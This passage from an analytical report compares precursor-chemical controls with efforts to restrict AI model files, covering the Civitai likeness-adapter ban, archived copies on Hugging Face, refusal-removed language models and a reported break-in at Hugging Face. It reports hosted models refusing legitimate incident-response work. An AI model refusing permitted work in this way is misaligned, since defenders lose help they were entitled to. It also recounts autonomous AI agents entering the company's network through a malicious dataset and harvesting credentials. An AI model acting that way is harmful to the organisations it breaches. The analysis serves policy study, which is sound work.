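Giommoni and colleagues examined 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective.

| Type of intervention | Number studied | Effective |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on wholesale trade | 10 | 5 |
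| Rules on retail sales | 25 | 7 |
| Closure of companies diverting chemicals | 2 | 2 |

The sample is small, and a control that worked for a few months counts the same as one that worked for years, but the pattern fits the American studies. Both closures had large effects. When Mexico closed a pharmaceutical company in 2007, admissions for methamphetamine treatment fell by 56% in Mexico and 48% in Texas, and the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past month fell by 45%.

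The most lasting success came from controlling sodium permanganate, which cocaine producers had begun to use in place of a chemical that was already controlled. After the United States listed it in 2006, the price of cocaine doubled and the share of Americans who had used it in the past year fell by 32%. The market showed little sign of recovery after at least five years. Giommoni and colleagues consider results this large remarkable enough to need confirmation. Every country gets its cocaine from South America, so a real shortage should also appear in other countries' data, but researchers have not yet looked for it there.

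Effects on methamphetamine usually lasted four months to two years. Heroin producers took two to five years to recover from the 1988 act. Giommoni and colleagues suggest that methamphetamine recovers faster because its makers can change ingredients or move their laboratories, whereas heroin and cocaine producers have fewer alternatives.

The failures had several causes. In 2005 the United States restricted mixtures containing a heroin precursor, but the rule changed nothing because producers mostly used the pure chemical. When new limits on medicines took effect, Czech producers got the medicines from neighbouring countries. After Canada tightened its rules in 2003, the purity of American methamphetamine rose by about 16 percentage points, apparently because Mexican producers took over the business.

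Australia's Project STOP, a shared pharmacy log much like the American one, had mixed results. One research team found that police detected more laboratories once 90% of Queensland's pharmacies had joined, and another found no change in production. Detections may have risen because the log helped police find laboratories, but neither result suggests that production fell.

None of the 26 studies examined in any depth how strictly officials enforced the rules, so a law that failed might have worked with more inspectors. The studies also treated each law as a whole, so they cannot show whether the record-keeping, the purchase limits or the inspections produced its effects.

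### Did controls in China reduce fentanyl deaths?

The review found no eligible study of fentanyl, the synthetic opioid behind most American overdose deaths in recent years. Deaths from synthetic opioids rose more than 25-fold in 15 years and reached 76,000 in 2023. The annual rate fell by over a third by the end of 2024, which hardly anyone had expected. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov et al., *Science*, January 2026) argued that the trade had suffered a major disruption, "possibly tied to Chinese government actions".

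Several kinds of evidence suggest that fentanyl became scarcer. The purity of fentanyl powder seized in the United States fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024, and seizures declined too. Mentions of fentanyl shortages on Reddit jumped in mid-2023. Deaths also fell in Canada, where drug policies are quite different but producers buy precursors from China as well.

The evidence about China is thinner. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *China played big role in reducing opioid deaths, research suggests* (2026) reported that China arrested about 300 people and restricted roughly 55 more substances after a summit with the United States in November 2023. According to the Chinese embassy, China closed 286 companies between October 2023 and August 2025 and removed about 160,000 advertisements. But deaths had begun to fall months before the summit. Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the *Science*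 paper, suggested that China may have begun its crackdown earlier without announcing it. Vanda Felbab-Brown of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, doubted this because relations were poor and Beijing would have wanted credit for it. An employee of a Chinese chemical manufacturer told the Inquirer that selling controlled chemicals to customers abroad, including in Mexico, was still "not much trouble".

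#### The argument over purity

Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues published the most detailed reply, *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, in September 2026. They checked whether deaths had risen when purity rose, as one would expect if purity controlled the death rate. Between July 2022 and September 2023, measured purity doubled from 12.8% to 25.8%. Over the same months, the rate of fentanyl deaths fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose only in the West, by 9%.

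Purity and deaths did fall together after that, by roughly half in every region. But two series that both decline over a year will correlate even if they are unrelated. Dasgupta and colleagues showed this with consumer price inflation, which correlated with overdose deaths more strongly than purity did in the original paper (0.63 against 0.37). They therefore removed the trends and checked whether unexpected monthly changes in purity matched unexpected changes in deaths. Nationally, one percentage point of purity was associated with 0.026 deaths per 100,000 people a month. Purity fell by 13.5 points between October 2023 and September 2024, which at that rate would account for a fall of about 0.35 in the monthly death rate. The actual fall was between 0.72 and 1.02, depending on the region. By this rough estimate, weaker fentanyl explains between a third and a half of the decline, but the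 national model failed one of its statistical checks and the estimate could easily be wrong.

Part of the rise and fall in purity may reflect a change in what the DEA's laboratories tested. In 2023 they concentrated on seizures of more than 800 grams, which tend to be purer than what users buy on the street. This weakens both the original argument and the reply to it. If the national figures do not measure the purity of what people were taking, their failure to match deaths in Ohio or Georgia is poor evidence against a shortage.

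Urine tests also provide evidence of weaker fentanyl, independent of police seizures. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, a study of people entering treatment in Chicago between 2023 and 2025, found less fentanyl in their urine each year, while morphine levels stayed the same. Lower purity does not necessarily mean that dealers sold fewer bags or pills, as Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* pointed out. The magazine also warned that disrupting supply brings new adulterants with their own dangers.

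Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, considered the main alternatives. Reuter also co-wrote the *Science* paper. They found that access to naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and to the treatment drug buprenorphine had changed too little to explain a halving of fentanyl deaths. They took the spread of xylazine, a veterinary sedative that dealers mix with fentanyl, more seriously because many users dislike it and take less. Dasgupta and colleagues favour a combination of causes, including safer habits and fewer new users, and note that stimulant deaths also fell. But many stimulant deaths also involve fentanyl. According to Midgette and Reuter, overdose deaths that did not involve fentanyl have stayed at around 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018, which suggests that something specific to fentanyl changed.

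Fentanyl almost certainly became weaker, which probably saved lives, though how many is uncertain. Chinese precursor controls plausibly caused this, but that is unproven. The DEA reported in 2025 that many Mexican producers were struggling to get key chemicals. This supports a shortage in 2024 but does not establish what started the decline in mid-2023.

### Substitutes for listed chemicals

Fentanyl producers have repeatedly changed their supplies. When China restricted finished fentanyl and related drugs in 2019, Mexican groups made fentanyl themselves from Chinese precursors. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs had already begun listing those precursors, adding NPP and ANPP to Table I in 2017. It added 4-AP, boc-4-AP and norfentanyl in 2022, and 4-piperidone and 1-boc-4-piperidone in 2024.

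Producers turned to the chemicals listed in 2022 largely because the first listing had made NPP and ANPP harder to buy. The switch took three years at most, since the United States had already put 4-AP and norfentanyl under national control in 2020. The UN listed the 2022 group five years after the first listing. China, where most of the sellers were, did not control that group until September 2024, more than a year after deaths began to fall. If China caused the fall, it must have done so by putting pressure on companies rather than by listing those chemicals.

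Some substitutes are ordinary industrial chemicals from earlier in the process. Others are designer precursors, which according to the INCB have no recognised lawful use, so officials can ban them without harming anyone. The newest intervention in Giommoni and colleagues' review dates from 2010, before designer precursors became common, so the successes described in the review may be harder to repeat.

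Even so, a substitute takes time to find and usually costs more or works less well at first, and people may use less of the drug in the meantime. Dealers can undo this benefit by making up for a weak product with something more harmful. For this reason, *Beyond the “fentanyl drought”*, a response from the International Network of People who Use Drugs (INPUD), objects to treating a disrupted supply as a success in itself.

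### Explosives in Europe

No comparable study seems to exist for the EU's controls on explosives precursors. The first EU-wide regulation applied from September 2014. Terrorists nevertheless used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. The EU replaced the regulation with a stricter one in 2019. Its legislators wrote that the old regulation had helped to reduce the threat, but they gave no figures.

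Bombings in Europe are too rare for the statistical methods that worked for methamphetamine controls. If an average year had five, chance alone would produce three or fewer in about one year out of four, so a fall of that size after a new law would be weak evidence that the law worked. The EU rules also took effect in every member state on the same date, so none can serve as a comparison. Researchers could compare states that license purchases with states that ban them, but with so few attacks they probably could not detect a difference even if there were one.

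Attackers can also switch to vehicles or knives, as many in Europe did after 2015. The controls could therefore reduce bombings without reducing deaths by as much. The rules also generate reports of suspicious purchases, which may matter more than any effect on supply because a single report can expose a plot. Judging that would require police records that governments seldom publish. For now, nobody can credibly attribute a particular fall in attacks to the regulation.

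### Testing the conditions on adapters

Precursor controls have worked best when few suppliers handled a bulky chemical that producers could not easily replace, and when governments abroad cooperated. Applying these conditions to model components is an extrapolation, but it gives some idea of what a model hub could expect from similar controls.

#### Few suppliers

This condition partly holds, because a few hubs account for most downloads. Removing a file from a large hub is also much simpler than closing a chemical company. But the 1995 closures soon caused a shortage because laboratories use up their chemicals, whereas downloaded files do not run out.

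Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded an abusive adapter and 500 more download it each month. If every hub removes it for four months, the time methamphetamine prices took to recover, the removal prevents at most 2,000 downloads and does not affect the 10,000 people who already have the file. Removal is therefore most effective early, before many people have the file, whereas a chemical control can work against producers who have been in business for years.

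#### Bulky goods

Adapters do not meet this condition because they don't have to be shipped. Even fentanyl, which requires much smaller quantities of precursors than methamphetamine, depends on parcels that customs officers can open, whereas an adapter can be sent by email. A merged model takes longer to download but is otherwise as easy to share.

#### No easy substitute

Most adapters also fail this condition. Fentanyl producers needed up to three years to switch to new chemicals, while a new likeness adapter can be made in an evening. A control on model copies with their refusals removed resembles the American rule on chemical mixtures that heroin producers didn't use, because people can often use the original model instead.

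Strong base models are different because few companies both can afford to train one and choose to release the weights. In this way they are like ephedrine, which amateurs cannot make at home. The comparison supports controls on developers before they release a model's weights.

#### Small producers and large ones

Limits on shop sales of cold medicines closed many small laboratories but didn't reduce methamphetamine use, because large producers supplied the same customers. Small producers account for more of the problem with likeness adapters. A teenager who wants sexual images of a classmate has no reason to buy them from an organised group while they are easy to make, and may give up if making them becomes difficult. Controls that make this harder could therefore prevent some of the abuse, even if they would hardly affect a criminal business.

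Nudification websites could replace the supply lost to a control on hubs, as Mexican laboratories did for methamphetamine. If hubs remove adapters, the teenager can still upload one photograph to a website that will make the images. A control on hubs would therefore need to be combined with action against these websites, which the British and EU laws described earlier make possible. For language models, the greater worry is often a skilled group that can edit a model on its own, and the evidence from methamphetamine suggests that a retail control would have little effect on such groups.

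#### Cooperation abroad

Files cross borders more easily than chemicals, which makes this condition easier to meet in some ways and harder in others. A large hub can remove an adapter for every country at once, without the years of negotiation that a UN listing takes. But a single hub in a country that won't cooperate can also supply the whole world, whereas the Czech producers had to carry their medicines over the border.

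Governments would also have to cooperate over base models, since Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight ones. The record on fentanyl is discouraging. China and the United States have cooperated at times, but the Inquirer describes that cooperation as fragile and says it has often collapsed when relations worsened. After a year's breakdown, chemical controls can resume with the next shipment, but AI models released during such a breakdown will remain available.

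## What happened when model hubs removed adapters

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models and adapters made to depict real people. It had been the main public source of likeness adapters, so the ban is a rough natural experiment in what a hub can achieve by removing them. But any later change in abuse could also have other causes. MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, closed in early May, and the US Congress had just passed the Take It Down Act, a law against sharing such images.

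### What Civitai hosted

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai at the end of 2024, four-fifths of them LoRA adapters. Users had downloaded the models 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The researchers also labelled a separate sample by hand and found about 2,000 models of real people, 96% of which depicted women. Fewer than 200 of these models were on Hugging Face.

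The tag covered people who were hardly famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. About 2,800 accounts had uploaded the models. Half had uploaded just one, while a single user had uploaded 975.

Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages, but it allowed adapters that could make them. An uploader could therefore illustrate an adapter with a clothed portrait, and anyone who downloaded it could make sexual images. One in seven models of celebrities was tagged "sexy". Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, examined more than 40 million images on the site and found that the share classed as "not safe for work" rose from 41% to 80% in two years. Neither study could observe what people made on their own computers.

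Civitai did better when it actively enforced a rule. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make realistic pictures of minors.

### The payment firms' demands

Civitai changed its rules under pressure from its payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the first changes, in April 2025. Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes. It kept likeness adapters but stopped people from earning money on content showing real people, and made that content harder to find. The loss of income probably mattered little to most makers. Hawkins and colleagues estimate that all the tips ever paid for celebrity models came to about $1,500, or four cents a model.

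A month later Civitai banned the models themselves, whether or not their makers intended them for sexual images. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the company also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe. The site expected the ban to make non-consensual pornography harder to produce, "at least temporarily".

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people. That fits the earlier count fairly well, since users were adding about 2,400 celebrity models a month by the end of 2024 and some uploaders never used the tag. The deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people might have wanted for satire.

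Tensor.Art, another hub for image models, restricted pornographic and celebrity models for the same reason. It called the restrictions temporary, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*, but they may have lasted. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the hubs in January 2026 and, in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, still described the site as actively moderating sexual content.

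### Where the files went

Civitai gave the original uploaders "a short period of time" before it deleted their models, and other users also took advantage of the delay. These users had already begun to organise an archive on the chat service Discord. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face by July 2025. That was at most a tenth of what Civitai had deleted, but the archivists were still adding more.

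The copies had names like "Test model", so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not find them. Visitors had to know about a separate website, where they could enter a model's old name, old address or fingerprint and get a link to the copy. 404 Media found the copies by entering data from Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models, which included the fingerprints. Hugging Face could presumably have used the same list to block the copies, since the archivists wanted exact copies, which would have the same fingerprints as the originals.

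*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) measured the survival of banned models more broadly, using 23,947 image models from eight hubs, all advertised for uses that at least one major hub prohibits or restricts. A third of the models were on an archive site with no content policy, and its listings jumped the day after Civitai's first rule change. About 12% of the collection, or nearly 2,900 models, remained accessible through the archive after their original hubs banned them.

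Only 935 of the 23,947 models that Wang and colleagues counted depicted real people. They searched for words such as "nudify" and counted only models whose pages advertised a restricted use, so they would have missed a copy called "Test model". Their count therefore doesn't show that likeness adapters had fallen from 34,439 to 935. Nobody seems to have published a later count of the 5,000 copies on Hugging Face.

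The archive site mostly lists files stored on model hubs, so its links stop working if the hubs delete those files.

### Did people use them less?

Civitai's celebrity models together averaged about 570,000 downloads a month up to the end of 2024. To match that, the 5,000 copies would need to average about 115 downloads a month each. Many probably get fewer because they are hard to find, but this is a guess. Hugging Face publishes monthly download figures, so a researcher with the list of deleted models could check this for adapters that have their own pages.

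Some of the sharing probably moved to the message board 4chan after Civitai's removals, though the evidence is indirect. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that mentions of adapters, models and similar resources on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, two months after the removals. Users who asked for resources mostly wanted tools to make images themselves. In one exchange, a user explained that a skilled maker shared adapters only by torrent "because he is American", presumably to reduce the legal risk.

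*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) tracked several sites through the passage of the Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepfakes. Activity moved between sites and showed no sign of slowing overall. It surged on one site as early as March, which suggests that some users follow the news and move in advance. In five of the seven communities affected, sections for sexual deepfakes grew faster than other sections of the same platforms.

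These results are discouraging, but the people who post on such forums are the least likely to give up. A teenager who looked for an adapter on Civitai, found nothing and lost interest would not appear in the data. The forums could therefore stay busy while casual use fell.

However, a casual user doesn't need the adapter if someone else will make the picture. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a 4chan board where people post such requests. They identified 24,105 sexual images and videos in 41 days, nearly all of them AI-generated. A small group of producers made much of this material, and the busiest made 780 items. One producer who saved an adapter before the ban can make images for many people who would never have found a copy.

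Of the people depicted, 55.8% were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that difference is due to where researchers looked, since MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities. The large share of non-celebrities still limits what Civitai's ban could achieve, because most of the banned adapters depicted people with some public following, and newer tools can make a fake nude of anyone from one photograph without a likeness adapter.

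### Sexual images on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The policy is less clear about adapters that merely reproduce a real person's face. Hawkins and colleagues quoted a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented, and thought all the likeness models they found on Hugging Face probably broke it. 404 Media read the policy in July 2025 and found nothing that explicitly forbade such models.

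Hugging Face has been slow to remove even files that plainly break its rules. Journalists at the AI news site Transformer sent the company links to adapters for sexual images of celebrities for their article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. One adapter, which had been available for nearly five months, depicted an actress who looked like a teenager. Hugging Face removed only some of the files and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. Its spokesperson said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report what they found.

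Transformer looked again in June 2026, and its article *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes one user who offered more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of public figures, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. The file names indicated that the adapters were for a pornographic base model, so a simple text search could have found them. By then, Hugging Face had removed the adapter of the teenage-looking actress, but most of the accounts from the previous year's investigation still existed, some without their old files.

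A month later, Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics, a European non-profit, studied Spaces, the tools that run on Hugging Face's own servers (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). They asked the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated picture, in plain words and without tricks, and seven did. The researchers also had a language model read the code of popular Spaces. Only 3% seemed to check their output for forbidden material, and none checked the user's request.

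To find out what people wanted, they published their own image-editing Spaces, which only recorded requests and returned an error message. They did not advertise the Spaces for sexual images, but 73% of the 1,081 requests received in a week were sexual. Most of these asked the tool to undress or sexualise someone in an uploaded picture, and 6.7% concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognisable person. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, pointed out that the EU was banning nudification apps while the tools were available on the hub, further up the supply chain.

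In response to the findings, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, sent Hugging Face a letter asking how it reviewed Spaces and how many it had removed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). According to the letter, Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted, and said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform.

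The following week, AI Forensics announced a prototype in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) that automatically tests whether a Space can make such images. The prototype suggests that Hugging Face could find the worst tools without waiting for journalists. It doesn't refute what the company said, though, because testing each tool is much less work than checking every request to it.

### Language models without refusals

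Researchers have counted refusal-removed language models on Hugging Face in several ways:

| Count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, 2025 | "Uncensored" language models | 11,598 |
| Stokel-Walker, July 2026 | Models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" | More than 6,500 |
| *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026 | Models, copies and data sets linked to removing safeguards | 12,360 |

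The July 2026 figure is lower, but it includes only models that their uploaders had tagged, so it is not evidence of a decline. Even the highest figure is less than half a percent of the models on the site.

Demand for these models is considerable. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use them, found an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. A few models account for much of that total, and even the tenth most popular had more than 2.5 million downloads. Only 16.5% of the models were labelled as not suitable for all audiences.

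According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), only 3,471 of the 12,360 items were original edited models. Another 8,164 were compressed versions, which need less memory and so run on cheaper computers. A hub that removes an original therefore has to find two or three smaller copies too. The same study found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a software-sharing site, that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. Deleting a model from Hugging Face would break any application that downloads it from there until someone changed the link. A programmer could do that easily, but the break might stop a user who knows only how to install the application.

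#### One removal in October

Hugging Face also forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model that no longer refuses harmful requests can help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) examined how the company handles this difference between what a model can do and what it was designed to do.

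In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. A month later, the same uploader still had another version with refusals removed on the site, available to anyone who accepted its conditions. The uploader claimed it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people still offered models they advertised for attacks, and one claimed theirs had written working ransomware in tests.

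Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed one model and left the others. If it were applying a rule about advertised purpose, it should have removed several more. It may be acting on individual complaints. The company does not appear to have changed its policy on these models by mid-November.

#### Critics and makers

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove a model's safeguards themselves. He objects to a large hub giving the modified model to everyone, and calls it "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that such models were "certainly problematic". His company sells protection against cyberattacks, so he has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger.

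Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, regards refusals as censorship and says that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the same dispute, also reports his claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. That is hard to believe if "research" means the work of scientists, because the models average more than 15,000 downloads each, but most of the other users may be equally harmless.

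Woodward agrees that security professionals can use these models to investigate weaknesses. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks such benefits don't outweigh the risks, and notes that makers lose control of a model once they release it. Andrew Arditi, who helped discover how refusals work inside a model, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". He reportedly wants researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly every restriction.

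### Who enforces the rules

Payment firms have had the most effect so far. Civitai went from hiding likeness adapters to deleting them all in about a month because it could not easily do business without card payments. The DEA has similar power over chemical distributors through registration, but it must follow published rules and justify refusals, whereas a payment firm protects its own reputation and owes the site's users no explanation. Civitai first removed fetish material, much of which may have involved no real person, and left adapters of real women up for another month.

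Payment firms also have little power over people who don't need their services. The 4chan board is non-commercial, and the archivists gave their copies away. But some makers sell their work. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 models to a business that made models to order and had completed 914 commissions. Payment firms could probably pressure such a business. They may have less influence over Hugging Face, which has many corporate users. Those companies could make their own demands, though, and so could Nvidia if its purchase goes through.

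Enforcement at Hugging Face has relied mainly on journalists, who can report files but can't shut down the site. The company removed some of the files on the first list from the news outlet Transformer, but a brief further search found many more from the same uploaders. Such lists may carry more weight in future, because under the new British offences a host loses its protection once it knows what a file is, and a list could give it that knowledge.

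Governments have mostly asked questions so far. Hassan set a deadline of 20 August for a reply to the letter but threatened no penalty. The British and EU bans could give officials more power but are too new to have produced much evidence.

### Is removal pointless if copies survive?

The case against removal is that thousands of banned adapters reappeared within two months, the forums stayed busy, and anyone with about two dozen photographs can make a new adapter. With language models, users can often get what they want from the unedited original model.

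Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reject it. Many of those who make sexual images of others are minors, who may give up if the tools are hard to find. The researchers cite a study that found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though the pirated copies still existed.

Piracy is an imperfect parallel because someone who can't find a film for free can buy it, but there is no lawful version of a nude deepfake of a classmate. Some people who can't find an adapter will give up, and others will go to a nudification website or ask a stranger on a forum. The study of piracy measured how many people moved to a lawful product, so it doesn't estimate the size of either group.

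The history of image models is better evidence that convenience matters. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the weights private and filtered requests. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion that August, and abuse surged after other developers added tools that made the model easy to use. But removing a capability after people have saved copies will probably have a smaller effect than making it available for the first time did.

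The makers seem to think that moderation has some effect. Wang and colleagues found that some makers put forbidden words in their models' metadata so that stricter hubs would reject stolen copies. They would have no reason to do this if hubs never enforced their rules.

Civitai's ban probably reduced casual use of celebrity adapters, since most of the deleted files had not reappeared on Hugging Face by July 2025 and those that had were hard to find. The ban probably did little for people who are not famous, who would benefit more from safeguards on image-editing tools. A hub can require these safeguards when the tools run on its own servers. The case for removing language models modified to stop refusing requests is weaker, because the original models remain available.

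#### What would settle it

The most useful data for measuring the ban's effect would be total downloads of likeness adapters across all hubs, before and after the ban. Researchers could compare them with downloads of adapters for fictional characters, which the ban did not cover. For example, monthly downloads of likeness adapters, counting every known copy, might fall from 570,000 to 200,000 while downloads of fictional-character adapters fell by a tenth. Researchers would then expect about 513,000 likeness downloads a month without the ban, and could estimate that it prevented roughly 313,000 a month.

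Download counts don't measure abuse. Police and victims' hotlines could record which tool an offender used and where they found it. If cases involving adapters fell after May 2025 while those involving image editors rose by the same number, offenders probably just switched tools.

In July 2025, Hugging Face removed some of the adapters on Transformer's list and left up others by the same uploaders. Its download records may partly show how users responded. If downloads of the remaining adapters rose enough to make up for the missing ones, users switched to those instead. If they did not, some users probably gave up.

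## Harmless uses caught by controls, and the cost to open research

Civitai banned every adapter of a real person, including those made with the person's consent. A hub that tries to remove only harmful files will misclassify some, whatever test it uses. Because most adapters are harmless, even a fairly accurate test can flag more harmless files than harmful ones.

### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

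Suppose a hub hosts 100,000 adapters, of which 500 are harmful. The hub's test catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. These figures are illustrative, since no hub seems to have published its own.

- Harmful adapters flagged: 0.9 × 500 = 450
- Harmless adapters flagged: 0.02 × 99,500 = 1,990
- Total flags: 2,440

The test is right about 98% of all the adapters, yet only 450 of its 2,440 flags are correct, or 18%. If p is the harmful share of all adapters, s the share of harmful ones that the test catches and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

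share of flags that are correct = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

With the same test, the result depends heavily on p:

| Harmful adapters per 100,000 | Harmful ones flagged | Harmless ones flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 500 | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

A hub can therefore get better results from the same test by using it only where harmful files are more common, for instance on adapters from accounts that have already broken the hub's rules. Catching more of the harmful files hardly helps, because even if the test found all 500, only 20% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of correct flags to 69%.

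A second test of the same quality, run on the 2,440 flagged files, would leave 405 harmful files and about 40 harmless ones flagged, so 91% of the remaining flags would be correct. This optimistically assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Both would probably flag the teacher's chemistry adapter because it is good at chemistry.

False positives are also spread unevenly. An average rate of 2% could mean almost no wrong flags among watercolour styles and many among chemistry or anatomy adapters. Prolific uploaders are more likely to be wrongly flagged at least once. Someone who publishes 50 harmless adapters, each with an independent 2% chance of a wrong flag, has a 64% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A hub that closed accounts after a single flag would lose many of its most productive members.

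If the hub deleted every flagged file, it would delete 4.4 harmless adapters for each harmful one. That is worth doing only if leaving a harmful adapter online does more than 4.4 times as much damage as deleting a harmless one. Adapters that make fake nude images of classmates surely meet that threshold. Chemistry adapters may not, since a harmless one could help a thousand students and a harmful one may add little to what its base model can already do.

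### The break-in at Hugging Face

Filters on commercial language models make the same kind of mistake, and in July 2026 one such mistake affected Hugging Face. An autonomous system of AI agents had entered part of the company's network through a malicious data set, harvested credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a combination of its models, including one not yet released, drove the incident.

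To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. They first tried leading models hosted by other companies. The log was full of real attack commands, and according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune, citing a later account by the company, reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

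The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

This is the best-documented case of a safeguard hindering legitimate defenders, but it doesn't show that they needed a model with its refusals removed. Hugging Face named the ordinary release of GLM-5.2 and mentioned no edit to it. A rule against edited copies would not have affected Hugging Face's response, but a ban on Chinese open-weight models could have. The company wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need one.

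OpenAI already had a partial remedy in Trusted Access, a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models. Hugging Face joined it only after the break-in, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. Vetting takes time, so a team that applies during an attack may not be approved until the attack is over. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reported that Anthropic said it is instead adjusting its filters' false positive rate.

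### Other people with harmless reasons

Some people have good reasons to want a model without refusals. A moderation team that trains software to recognise threats needs thousands of examples. It can collect real ones, which involve real victims, or ask a language model to invent them, but an ordinary model may decline. Safety researchers need copies of a model with the refusals removed to measure what an attacker could get from it. A university group that can download such a copy saves the cost of making one.

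Others want to remove political censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Most people outside China would call that an improvement. A test that counted all refusals together might still flag R1 1776, because it refuses less often than the original. The hub can reduce this problem by testing political questions and dangerous requests separately.

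The people who edit the models have more difficulty separating harmless uses from harmful ones. Perplexity trained its model on the censored subjects, but the usual methods for making an "uncensored" model weaken refusals in general. Someone who only wants a frank account of Chinese history may therefore download a model that also helps with hacking, and a hub that removes the model takes away the history along with the hacking help.

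Likeness adapters also have lawful uses. A hub could require the subject's written consent, which would protect adapters made with permission but exclude satirists, whose subjects are unlikely to sign. Exempting adapters of politicians from this requirement would let satirists continue, but it would also protect people who make sexual images of politicians, which is already a common form of abuse.

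### The same problem in chemical law

Controls on cold medicine also affect people who never intended any harm. Showing an identity card at a pharmacy takes only a minute, but buyers were harmed more when manufacturers replaced pseudoephedrine in many products with phenylephrine, which shops could sell from open shelves. In September 2023, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously that phenylephrine does not work as a decongestant when swallowed at the recommended dose. By then, many people with blocked noses had been buying it instead of pseudoephedrine for more than fifteen years.

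Farmers fared better under the EU's explosives-precursor rules. The regulation bars the public from buying concentrated ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, but it counts farmers as professional users, even if they farm part-time on a small plot. Hobbyists such as the printmaker with the nitric acid get no such exemption, so their access depends on whether their country issues licences.

The farmers' exemption works because a seller can check that a customer farms. A similar exemption would be difficult to apply on a hub where a security tester, a novelist and a teenager may all have anonymous accounts. Many adapter users are hobbyists, so exempting only professionals would exclude much of the community that makes adapters.

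### What licensing did to research on pathogens

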